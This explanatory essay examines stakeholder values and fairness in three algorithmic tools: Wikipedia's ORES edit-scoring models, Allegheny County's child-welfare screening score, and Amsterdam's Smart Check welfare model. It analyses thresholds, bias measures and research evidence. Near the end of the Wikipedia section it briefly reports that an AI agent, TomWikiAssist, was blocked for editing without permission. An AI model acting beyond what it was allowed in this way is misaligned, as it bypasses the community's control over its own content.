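When Wikipedia's popularity surged between 2005 and 2007, volunteers built anti-vandalism tools that used machine predictions and standard warning messages to remove bad edits quickly. Newcomers who made honest mistakes got the same cold treatment as vandals, and the number of active editors began to fall steadily. Aaron Halfaker, who led the later work on ORES, wanted more people to be able to experiment with other kinds of tools.

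Volunteers supplied much of the training data by labelling edits on a form that hid who had made them. The form asked separately about damage and good faith because patrollers had told the developers they wanted to treat vandals and confused beginners differently. However, the finished model did use information about the editor. In one example, ORES estimated the probability of damage at 6.1% if the editor had an account and 8.8% if the same edit came from someone without one.

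The direct stakeholders were the programmers who built ORES into their tools, the Foundation's own product teams, and the patrollers who used the results. One of these tools, Huggle, presents suspicious edits for quick review. New editors were mostly indirect stakeholders, as were readers, who see the vandalism that patrollers miss and lose the good material they remove. Some tools served beginners directly. One that Sage Ross built for students used ORES to calculate how adding a citation, an image or a heading would change a draft's predicted quality, then suggested the most useful change.

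Halfaker and Geiger give test results for the English damage model:

| 19,445 test edits | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging | 412 | 331 |
| Not damaging | 713 | 17,989 |

The model's accuracy is 94.6%. As with the sepsis alarm, a model that never flagged anything would score higher, at 96.2%.

Volunteers also found faults that the test scores had not revealed. On Italian Wikipedia, patrollers sorted the model's false positives by theme and noticed that many involved the word "ha". The developers had listed it as informal because it represents laughter in English, but in Italian it means "has". On Basque Wikipedia, a volunteer thought the article-quality model gave too much weight to category links. Removing them from the model slightly lowered its test scores, but editors said the new version better matched their own idea of quality.

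### What stakeholders wanted from ORES

For *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020), Smith, Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people: Halfaker, an intern who had helped to build ORES, three other Foundation employees, two outside researchers, two volunteer developers and seven editors. The team grouped their comments into themes, then posted a draft on a Wikipedia forum for other editors to check. Five values emerged:

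- Reduce the work of maintaining the encyclopedia.
- Leave the final judgement to humans.
- Support people who work in different ways.
- Engage positively with diverse groups of editors, including newcomers.
- Establish which people and algorithms the community can trust.

Smith and colleagues expected the groups to emphasise different values and were surprised to find no obvious conflict between them. This may be partly because the sample contained few newcomers, whom the team found hard to recruit, and nobody who was only a reader. Someone who gave up on Wikipedia after their first edit was reverted might have described the priorities differently.

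The conflicts they did find were between the values. Patrollers save work by reverting edits within seconds, but one developer thought this speed discouraged well-meaning people and that their mistakes could wait an hour or even a day. Huggle made the problem worse because it had no button for editing a page, so a patroller who saw an almost-good edit found it easier to revert than to fix.

Halfaker had personally made one such trade-off. ORES would have been more accurate if it had used editors' records of past warnings, but Halfaker left them out, explaining, "I don't want to look at rap sheets." Halfaker estimated that this nearly doubled the number of edits patrollers had to review.

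Halfaker also wanted outsiders to experiment freely, which was risky. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer built a program called Patrobot that reverted any edit ORES rated more likely damaging than not. At that setting the model's precision was 25%, so three in four of Patrobot's reverts were wrong. Patrobot ran for weeks, and the community could not turn it off.

### How a value changes a threshold

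ORES estimated the probability that an edit was damaging, and each tool's developer chose the threshold at which to act on it. The right threshold depends on what happens to the flagged edits. One threshold for English Wikipedia caught 75% of damaging edits while leaving patrollers only 12% of all edits to review. Only about 22% of the flagged edits were actually damaging, which is tolerable if a human checks each one. The editors whom Smith and colleagues interviewed preferred to catch more damage even if that meant more false alarms, as long as people made the final decision.

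The same setting would do serious harm in a program that reverts edits automatically. As a hypothetical example, suppose an edition receives 10,000 edits a day and a model flags 1,200, of which 300 are damaging. A program reverts the flagged edits with the highest scores, and patrollers check the rest at ten a minute.

| Threshold for automatic reverts (hypothetical) | Damaging edits reverted | Good edits reverted | Of these, by newcomers | Patrollers' time |
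|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95 | 5 | 4 | 110 minutes |
| Medium | 200 | 50 | 40 | 95 minutes |
| Low | 260 | 240 | 190 | 70 minutes |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one saves patrollers 40 minutes a day but removes 186 more good edits by newcomers. All three rows use the same model. A community that cares only about saving work would choose the low threshold, while one that allows at most 50 good newcomer edits to be removed a day would choose the medium one.

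Smith and colleagues propose letting communities state such preferences directly. In one of their examples, a community asks for the model that makes the fewest mistakes against newcomers while keeping its overall error rate below 10%. The community would also have to say how much damage the model must catch, because a model that flagged nothing would meet both conditions.

### Building a tool around stakeholders' values

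The interview study followed a method that Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) set out in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*. It adapts value sensitive design to algorithms, in five steps:

1. Identify the stakeholders and study their values and goals.
2. Choose algorithms that reflect these and build prototypes.
3. Work out with the community how to test them.
4. Deploy the algorithms, gather feedback and revise them.
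5. Evaluate whether stakeholders accept the algorithms, whether the algorithms are accurate, and how they affect the community.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on recruitment for WikiProjects, groups of editors who work together on a topic such as medicine or military history. They surveyed project members and found a tension between the values of organisers, who preferred recruits with some experience, and the needs of Wikipedia as a whole, which had to keep its beginners. The team therefore ranked experienced editors and beginners separately, so that the experienced editors could not crowd out the beginners. Organisers also disliked the idea of automated invitations, so the software only recommended editors, and organisers sent the invitations themselves. After the first batch, organisers complained that some of the recommended editors had been in trouble for vandalism, so the team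 added a filter.

Over six months, 16 organisers received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. They invited beginners about as often as experienced newcomers (32% and 34% of those recommended). The simplest algorithm, which counted a person's recent edits to articles on the project's topic, did best. Organisers invited 47% of the people it suggested, compared with 16% to 28% for the other three.

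The effects on the newcomers were more mixed. Zhu and colleagues compared each person's edits to the project's articles in the week before and the week after. Among experienced newcomers (those with 100 to 999 edits), activity fell by 19% for people whom an organiser had invited and by 62% for suitable candidates who received no message. Invitations made no detectable difference to beginners, and standard messages from the researchers made none to either group. Organisers chose whom to invite, so they may have picked the people most likely to stay. The test shows that organisers accepted the tool, but gives little reason to think it helped Wikipedia keep its beginners.

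### How flags affected unregistered editors

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, measured how ORES affected the people whose edits it scored. They studied a feature on 23 language editions that put coloured marks beside recent edits whose scores crossed certain thresholds. Edits just above and just below a threshold are much alike, except that only those above it are marked, so a jump in reverts at the threshold is a good estimate of the mark's effect.

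The researchers were interested in people who edit without an account. Patrollers tend to watch these unregistered editors closely and may overlook similar mistakes by registered ones. The table gives the estimated share of edits that other people reverted within 48 hours.

| Mark | Editor | Just below the threshold | Just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
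| "Maybe damaging" | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging" | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging" | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

The marks narrowed the gap between the two groups from 8.9 percentage points to 4.9 at the lower threshold and from 18 to 5.7 at the higher one, even though ORES itself was biased against unregistered editors. Someone who had tested only the model for bias might well have predicted that the marks would widen the gap.

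Unregistered editors still had more of their edits reverted when a mark appeared. The gap with registered editors narrowed because reverts of registered editors rose even faster, so unregistered editors were no better off. It is harder to establish whether the extra reverts were justified. TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured the share of reverts that a third person undid. For unregistered editors at the "likely damaging" threshold, it fell slightly, from 3.08% to 2.81%. This is weak evidence of better decisions, since a beginner's good edit may be reverted without anyone noticing.

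Other results suggest the opposite. Registered editors without a profile page are often new. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, a mark raised their revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1%, while the rate for editors with a profile page rose only from 4% to 7.4%. At the highest threshold, "very likely damaging", marks also had a larger effect on unregistered editors than on registered ones, but this result is less reliable because programs on some editions revert edits automatically. The team could not determine whether reverts rose or fell overall after the feature's launch.

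Halfaker, who created ORES, co-wrote this study and the interview and recruitment studies, which together make up most of this evidence. The unfavourable findings make that evidence more credible, and the flagging study relies largely on public records that others can check.

### A community that can refuse

Newer models have since replaced ORES. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one built with data from 47 languages. It was more accurate than ORES and less biased against certain groups of contributors. Smaller editions stand to gain the most from the wider language coverage. Given the results of the flagging study, however, fairer scores may not lead to fairer reverts.

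Volunteers have been much less willing to accept AI that writes. In 2025 the Foundation paused a trial of AI-written article summaries after editors objected. In March 2026 Wikipedia barred editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to polish their own text or help with translation, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Wikipedia later blocked an AI agent, TomWikiAssist, for editing without permission. Co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June that newer models make things up less often but that the problem remains "very, very bad", as Kitson reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026). Wales would still welcome agents that alert editors to news they might miss. ORES's stakeholders had asked for the same division of labour, in which software points things out and people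 decide.

Few operators have users as powerful as Wikipedia's editors. The Wikimedia Foundation's staff leave editorial decisions to these volunteers, who can also write their own tools and inspect ORES's code and training data. The Foundation is funded by donations, so it has less to gain than an advertising company from holding readers' attention. It also has good reason to consult editors before changing its software, because when it introduced a new image viewer in 2014, the resulting fight over who should decide on such changes badly damaged their trust in its developers.

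This power has limits. ORES's team had to approve every new model, and few volunteers have the skills to build one. Readers who might have liked the summaries had no comparable say in whether the trial continued. The Foundation has published a human rights assessment of AI, and such a review can consider people who take no part in editors' discussions.

Newcomers are in the weakest position because it is mostly established editors who can refuse a tool. Established editors objected to AI summaries and got them paused. But Halfaker and Geiger found that the quality-control processes that had driven beginners away, which were often hostile, remained largely unchanged more than a decade later.

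## The child-welfare screening score in Allegheny County

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), the first predictive model of its kind in child welfare. It helps staff decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. Unlike Wikipedia's editors, parents suspected of neglect can't refuse the tool, and a wrong decision can separate them from their child or leave the child in danger.

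### How a phone call becomes a score

Teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours report their worries about children to a hotline. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. For the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers 79,725 of these discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019, about 85% of its sample. The county investigated 44% of the discretionary reports.

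The AFST draws on county records about everyone in the report: children, parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator. The records cover earlier child-welfare reports, courts, jail, other county services and the child's birth. Race is not an input. For each child, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The software turns this probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener only the highest score in the household.

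Allegheny County's 2024 paper *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* sets out the rules for using the score:

| Highest score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Don't investigate |
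| Any other case | | The number | None |

Staff can override either default, but they need a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk case without investigating. The county says that the investigators who visit the family and the caseworkers who work with it afterwards never see the score.

### Removal as a proxy for harm

The county wants to find children who are in danger, but it has no direct record of danger, so the model predicts removal from the home instead. The county has good reasons to use removal, because it is serious, reliably recorded and requires a judge's order. Investigators also don't see the score, so a high score should not directly cause the removal it predicts. The first version of the AFST also predicted further reports to the hotline, but the county dropped this worse proxy because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

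The model predicts removal, which is an action of the child-protection system itself. Sarah Morris, a Denver lawyer who works with a state office for parents' legal defence, makes this objection in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, saying, "It's processing its own process." A child whom nobody investigates may stay at home however badly the parents behave, and a court may remove a child who would have been safe. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study which found that calls involving Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls involving White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They also cite research that attributes most of the racial gap in child-protection cases to differences in risk, which are closely tied to poverty. To whatever extent the Michigan pattern holds in Pittsburgh,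 an accurate model of removals will reproduce it.

Another problem, described in *AI Mismatches* (2025), is that the model predicts risk over the next two years, while call screeners mainly want to know whether a child is safe now. The score may be high for a trivial call about a family with a long record of contact with the county, or low for an alarming call about a family new to the county.

The county describes the score on its website as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". That wording leaves out the inference from removal to harm, which the critics dispute.

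### The county's case

Before 2016, Allegheny's screeners had access to the same records but no tool for assessing them and little guidance on how to weigh them. By the county's account, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The risk levels apparently come from the model, so these figures won't persuade anyone who doubts that the model measures risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues found inconsistency without relying on the score. Among 29 screeners who handled at least 20 calls both before and after the county introduced the tool, the gap between Black and White investigation rates varied much more between screeners before the change. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, says in an article carried by NCJA that nobody should have to make about 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information".

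In its 2024 paper, the county cites a California test of a model closely based on Allegheny's as evidence of accuracy. Researchers compared the 7% of children whom the model ranked highest with an equally large group whom a manual checklist ranked highest. In the model's group, 74.9% later entered foster care and 33.0% had a substantiated allegation of abuse, compared with 50.3% and 12.8% in the checklist's group. The model clearly predicted these outcomes better, though both record what child-protection agencies later decided.

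The county also commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, they found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. Their reasoning supports using the tool over those approaches to choose which families to investigate, but it doesn't help decide how many families the county should investigate, or for what.

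Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University evaluated the tool's effects under contract to the county. Their first evaluation, in 2019, suggested that the tool had improved the accuracy of decisions to investigate, mainly for White children. The county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, dated September 2023, summarises their second evaluation, which compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool existed with about 20,000 reported from October 2019 to March 2021, adjusting for age, race, sex, risk score and other factors. Reports of abuse, which the county must always investigate, served as a comparison group.

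The probability of an investigation rose by two percentage points overall. It fell for low-scoring children and rose substantially for high-scoring ones, as the county had intended. Over the following six months, new reports about the same children became less common in every risk group except the highest. Removals after an investigation also fell (p < 0.001), but the smaller fall among abuse reports could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.801).

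Some of the other results are less certain. The probability that an investigation led the county to open a case fell by 20%, but it fell by 18.4% for abuse reports too, so the tool was probably not the cause. The 2023 working version of Rittenhouse and colleagues' study found that case openings had gone up, and the county now calls the evidence inconclusive. Most of the later period also overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic. The Stanford team adjusted for changing conditions, but schools and doctors' offices, where many reports come from, were not working normally.

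Another weakness is that nearly all these outcomes are decisions by the same agency. The best evidence about children's safety comes from Larimer County, Colorado, where Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool. Showing screeners the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Hospital visits don't depend on a caseworker's judgement, so this result addresses much of the concern about circular targets, at least for Larimer. In 2024 Allegheny still listed evaluations of its own tool's effect on child safety as future work.

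### What call screeners made of it

Call screeners are the tool's direct stakeholders. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed them at work and interviewed them for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The screeners used details of the allegation to build an account of what was happening in the family, then decided how far to trust the score. They also knew that the model predicted something different from what they were trying to judge.

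Most workers who used the score didn't understand how it worked. They didn't know which data the model used or how much weight each item carried, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to see how the score would change, a practice that *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes as a collaborative "game". Others felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing with it required. They also thought managers discounted their feedback. The county accepts much of this and has promised new training and guidance on when overriding the score helps and when it makes decisions worse.

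There is good evidence that screeners did not follow the score blindly. An early technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they could not see, better than the wrong ones on their screens. An earlier study found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the default decisions to investigate.

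Human judgement may become a weaker safeguard as staff change. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that newer workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of people who had done the job before the tool arrived. But Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored mid-range scores and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on old data and lacked context. If staff behave this way, a score on its own would do little harm or good, but Allegheny's high-risk default is harder to ignore.

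### What parents and frontline workers wanted

Most research on predictive tools had asked indirect stakeholders, such as parents and children, only how to improve a design. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use these models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen identified themselves as parents affected by the child-welfare system, and 20 had worked or trained in child social work, with some overlap. Two workshops were for parents only, so that no parent had to speak in front of officials. The researchers explained how the models work, led an hour's discussion, and then asked each person for at least four ideas for changing the models or the system.

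Most participants opposed the current models because they thought the models made existing problems in child welfare worse. They proposed using the data to evaluate agencies and their workers instead of families, to tell teachers and doctors when *not* to make a report, and to help families before anything went wrong. Others wanted changes that required little or no technology. The county's summary of the study mentions giving families the money that agencies spend on models. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) finds the same complaint across the field's research, that models predicting maltreatment emphasize a family's deficits and include little about its strengths.

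The county replied that the concerns "did not appear justified" and that the researchers had not shown participants the evidence of narrowing racial gaps. This is a fair criticism on race, but that evidence doesn't address the objection of a parent who thinks the money would do more good if it were spent on rent.

The workshops have clearer limits as evidence about Pittsburgh, since most participants lived in New York or California. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and an organisation for affected parents, whose members are likely to be more critical than average. The participants included only one former foster youth and one adoptee, and the researchers excluded anyone under 18. A child the county wrongly leaves in a dangerous home has at least as much at stake as a parent it wrongly investigates, but no study of the AFST's stakeholders has consulted such children.

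### Policy choices inside the model

In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Marissa Gerchick and colleagues examined the model's design decisions and the values each one put into practice. The paper is a joint analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights cases. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both organisations, lists three of their main concerns: risk by association, excessive data collection, and the lack of any way to amend past data.

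The household score shows how a technical choice can become a policy. The screener sees the highest score of any child in the home, so another child can raise the displayed score but never lower it, provided the other children's scores stay the same. That makes sense for an agency that wants to avoid missing a child in danger, but it puts larger families at greater risk of an investigation. Using the records of everyone in the household similarly raises the risk for a mother if a relative in her household once went to jail.

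The score also uses county records of a parent's past, which the parent can't remove even after finishing treatment or leaving a violent partner. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* reports that using county services for mental-health conditions such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder could raise a family's score. The analysts write that such predictors "offer no means of recourse for families marked by these indicators", and conclude that the tool could be discriminating against parents with disabilities. HRDAG also lists race among the factors behind the score, which contradicts the developers' account of the inputs.

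Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's creators, defends its use of health data. She told the ABA Journal that she knew of no child-welfare risk assessment, on paper or by computer, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use. A screener without the AFST could look up the same records, but the model applies them to every family in the same way. This makes decisions more consistent, but it also means that a prejudice one worker might have had becomes a rule for all families.

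### Two comparisons by race

Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but more than half of reports involve a Black child. A screening tool can't change who gets reported. Researchers have disagreed about whether it makes decisions about which reports to investigate fairer. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compare the tool with.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, compared screeners' actual decisions with the decisions the score alone would have produced. The score alone would have led to a wider gap between Black and White families, and the workers narrowed it. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, and concluded that it had reduced the gap. These hypothetical figures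 show how both can be right:

| Who decides (hypothetical) | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners without a score | 50% | 39% | 11 points |
| The score alone | 56% | 38% | 18 points |
| Screeners with a score | 47% | 39% | 8 points |

In Allegheny County, screeners with a score do better than the score alone, and also better than screeners without one. Cheng and colleagues' comparison with the score alone matters to a county that is thinking of automating the decision or pressing staff to follow the score, while Rittenhouse and colleagues' comparison with screeners who have no score matters to a county deciding whether to introduce one. Rittenhouse and colleagues rightly object that the score-only scenario is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to work without people, but the high-risk default moves part of the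 way towards it.

Cheng and colleagues' result doesn't prove that workers deliberately corrected for bias, because screeners who ignored the score and tossed a coin would also narrow the gap. A summary by GroupLens, a research group that includes some of the same researchers, suggests that some overrides were more thoughtful. One worker checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, reasoning that a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today". But Rittenhouse and colleagues found that, at every level of risk, the county was still more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children. Staff may therefore have reduced the score's effect on the overall gap while continuing to treat families with similar scores differently.

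To estimate the tool's effect, Rittenhouse and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect on the gap = (Black rate − White rate) after − (Black rate − White rate) before

The gap in investigation rates was 10.9 percentage points before the tool was introduced and shrank by 3.3 points, or 31%, afterward. Among referrals with similar scores, allegations and family circumstances, the gap started at 6.4 points and shrank by 3.1, or 48%. It shrank most among the highest-scoring referrals, where investigation is usually the default, falling by 6 points from 9.2. These estimates assume that the two groups' investigation rates would have moved in parallel without the tool. In year-by-year estimates, the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened part of the way back, but the reduction among the highest-scoring referrals lasted.

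For removals within three months, the researchers also subtracted any change in the racial gap among abuse reports, which the tool did not affect. They estimated that the tool closed 48% of the gap, a result significant only at the 10% level. The county still cites 73% in its summaries, from the 2023 working version. That figure covered only families the county had investigated, whereas the newer one covers all referrals and uses a sample that ends before the pandemic. In the Stanford evaluation, the estimated reduction in the removal gap was 100%, but it was not statistically significant.

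A smaller gap could result from more unnecessary investigations of White families, so the 2026 study also counts errors. It treats an investigation as needed if the child was removed from home within six months. A second count instead uses whether investigators substantiated any allegation.

| Share of neglect referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
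| Not investigated, but a child removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no child removed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, but no allegation substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every figure improved, and Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool narrowed the racial gap while leaving both groups better off. However, among the highest-scoring families, investigations that did not lead to removal became more common. The researchers argue that these families may benefit from the help that follows and that missed cases are very harmful, but they concede that they don't know how much harm or good an investigation does. The parents in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops might well see more harm in investigations than the researchers do.

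Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan built the AFST under contract to the county and still work with it on other projects. They disclose this, along with interests in a data consulting company. Katherine Rittenhouse was not a developer. Five people, including Logan Stapleton and Haiyi Zhu, worked on all three of the critical 2022 studies of screeners, race and affected families. These ties don't disprove either side's figures, but outsiders must apply for access to the county's data before they can check them. The press has also overstated the case against the tool. Allegheny County lists a May 2022 response in which the Carnegie Mellon researchers corrected an Associated Press report about their work.

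### Whether better prediction answers a family's objection

In autumn 2021 Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have disabilities, took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital because she was refusing her bottle. She recovered, but the county took her into custody. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, says that when they asked how to get their daughter back, a caseworker replied, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The county says no caseworker should have known the score, and the discrepancy has not been resolved.

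A more accurate model would help parents like the Hackneys if the score had mistaken them for a different kind of family, but it would help much less if their complaint is that the county treats disability as danger. Suppose disabled and non-disabled parents neglect their children equally often, but courts remove children from 10% of the disabled parents and 5% of the others. A model that predicts removals accurately will rate the disabled parents as twice as risky on average. Better data would make that prediction more precise without making it fairer, much as better forecasts of spending would not have helped the sicker patients whom the hospital score ranked too low.

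Parents could also object to how the county uses its power, even if the model were flawless. They may want to see the score, correct the records behind it, or hear reasons they can dispute. An ACLU lawyer told the ABA Journal in 2023 that she knew of no agency that shared the score with parents under investigation. Officials in Larimer County planned to share it if they adopted their tool. One manager there called it "unethical not to share the score with families", according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*.

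Still, a family's objection can't settle the matter alone, because the child's interests may conflict with the parents'. If the AFST catches severe cases that screeners used to miss, abandoning it would harm some children, who can't easily campaign for themselves. Dropping the score would also leave the hotline, the records and the investigators in place. Accuracy therefore matters a great deal when a county is choosing between screening with and without a model, but much less to whether money and effort should go into screening at all, which is the question Stapleton and colleagues' participants raised.

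Oregon dropped a similar tool in 2022 after concerns about its effect on Black families, and California abandoned plans for one. Allegheny's tool remains in use in 2026. The US Justice Department began investigating possible disability discrimination in 2023, according to Frank, but neither side cites an announced outcome. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool, doubts that the investigation is continuing.

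The Hackneys sued the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors in 2024, alleging that officials had conspired to end their parental rights because of their disabilities. On 31 March 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case (WPXI, 2026). The Hackneys' claim rests on a parent's constitutional right to care for a child, so the defendants could not defeat it just by proving that the score predicts removals accurately.

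## Amsterdam's welfare-application model

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Like Allegheny County, the city wanted to use predictions to decide whom to scrutinize. Its officials took more precautions than most. They tested the model for bias before using it, consulted representatives of benefit recipients, gave journalists the code, and stopped the project when a live trial went badly. Some critics still thought the city should never have started it.

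### How the city built the model

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the city's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm after its officials had watched other Dutch authorities fail. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people claiming childcare benefits, and over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

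When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to an investigator. Investigators may demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. Payments may arrive late during an investigation. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

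Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them ending in rejection. It also hoped to help applicants, because someone who receives money in error may have to pay it back later. Officials projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates each feature's contribution to the score separately and adds them up, so that staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register,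 describes the procedure that followed: one employee checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether staff had judged a case "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. If staff had been too quick to suspect foreigners, the model would learn to flag them too often, much as Allegheny's model learns from past removals. The records were also unrepresentative. Staff had labelled more than half of the cases investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

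### Four measures of the same mistakes

The city tested whether the model made similar mistakes about different groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* repeats those tests and adds others. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the tests and officials ran them, returning only the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and officials could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results.

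Lighthouse Reports' percentages for the original model imply the following confusion matrices, scaled here to 1,000 applicants in each group:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and investigation-worthy (true positives, TP) | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, but not investigation-worthy (false positives, FP) | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but investigation-worthy (false negatives, FN) | 261 | 243 |
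| Not flagged, and not investigation-worthy (true negatives, TN) | 393 | 226 |

Four common measures of fairness come from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

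Of the 1,000 Dutch applicants, 530 were not investigation-worthy, and the model flagged 137 of those, or about 26%. It flagged 177 of the 403 non-Dutch applicants who were not investigation-worthy, or about 44%. Non-Dutch applicants do worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants do worse on the false discovery rate, meaning that the model is wrong more often when it flags a Dutch person. Accuracy in the narrow sense is 60% for Dutch applicants and 58% for the others, which gives hardly any sign of a problem.

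Different measures matter to different people. Applicants who have filled in the form correctly care about the false positive rate, which is their chance of being investigated anyway. An investigator with a flagged file cares about the false discovery rate, which is the chance that the investigation will be pointless.

The measures conflict because staff had judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants investigation-worthy, but 60% of the others. Suppose the city built a model that flagged half of all investigation-worthy applicants and 20% of the rest, whatever their nationality. It would flag 235 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants correctly and 106 wrongly, compared with 300 correctly and 80 wrongly for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. The false positive rate would be 20% for both groups, but the false discovery rate would be 31% for Dutch applicants and 21% for the others.

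The general relationship is

false discovery rate = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

where p is the share of a group that is investigation-worthy, s is the model's sensitivity and f is its false positive rate. If p differs between two groups and the model wrongly flags anybody, then s, f and the false discovery rate can't all be equal across the groups. Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing one gap will always widen another. That is too strong, because a more accurate model can shrink several gaps at once. A perfect model would have no false positives in either group, though it would still flag more people in the group with more investigation-worthy cases.

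### The value behind the city's choice

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm people, and that no group should bear more of this harm than another. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mainly measured the model's efficiency. Their choice put protecting people from undeserved suspicion ahead of making flags equally reliable for everyone. The false positive share was also practical, because staff can calculate it by checking only the applications that the model flags.

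However, this measure does more for groups than for individuals. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure to the Dutch level, so that the model wrongly flagged 137 out of 1,000 people in each group. Only 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were not investigation-worthy, so each of them would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts. A city that cared most about individual applicants who were not investigation-worthy would have chosen the false positive rate as its measure.

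As with the hospital risk score, these checks are reliable only if the recorded labels are correct. If staff had wrongly labelled some foreigners as worth investigating, the table would count flags against those people as correct.

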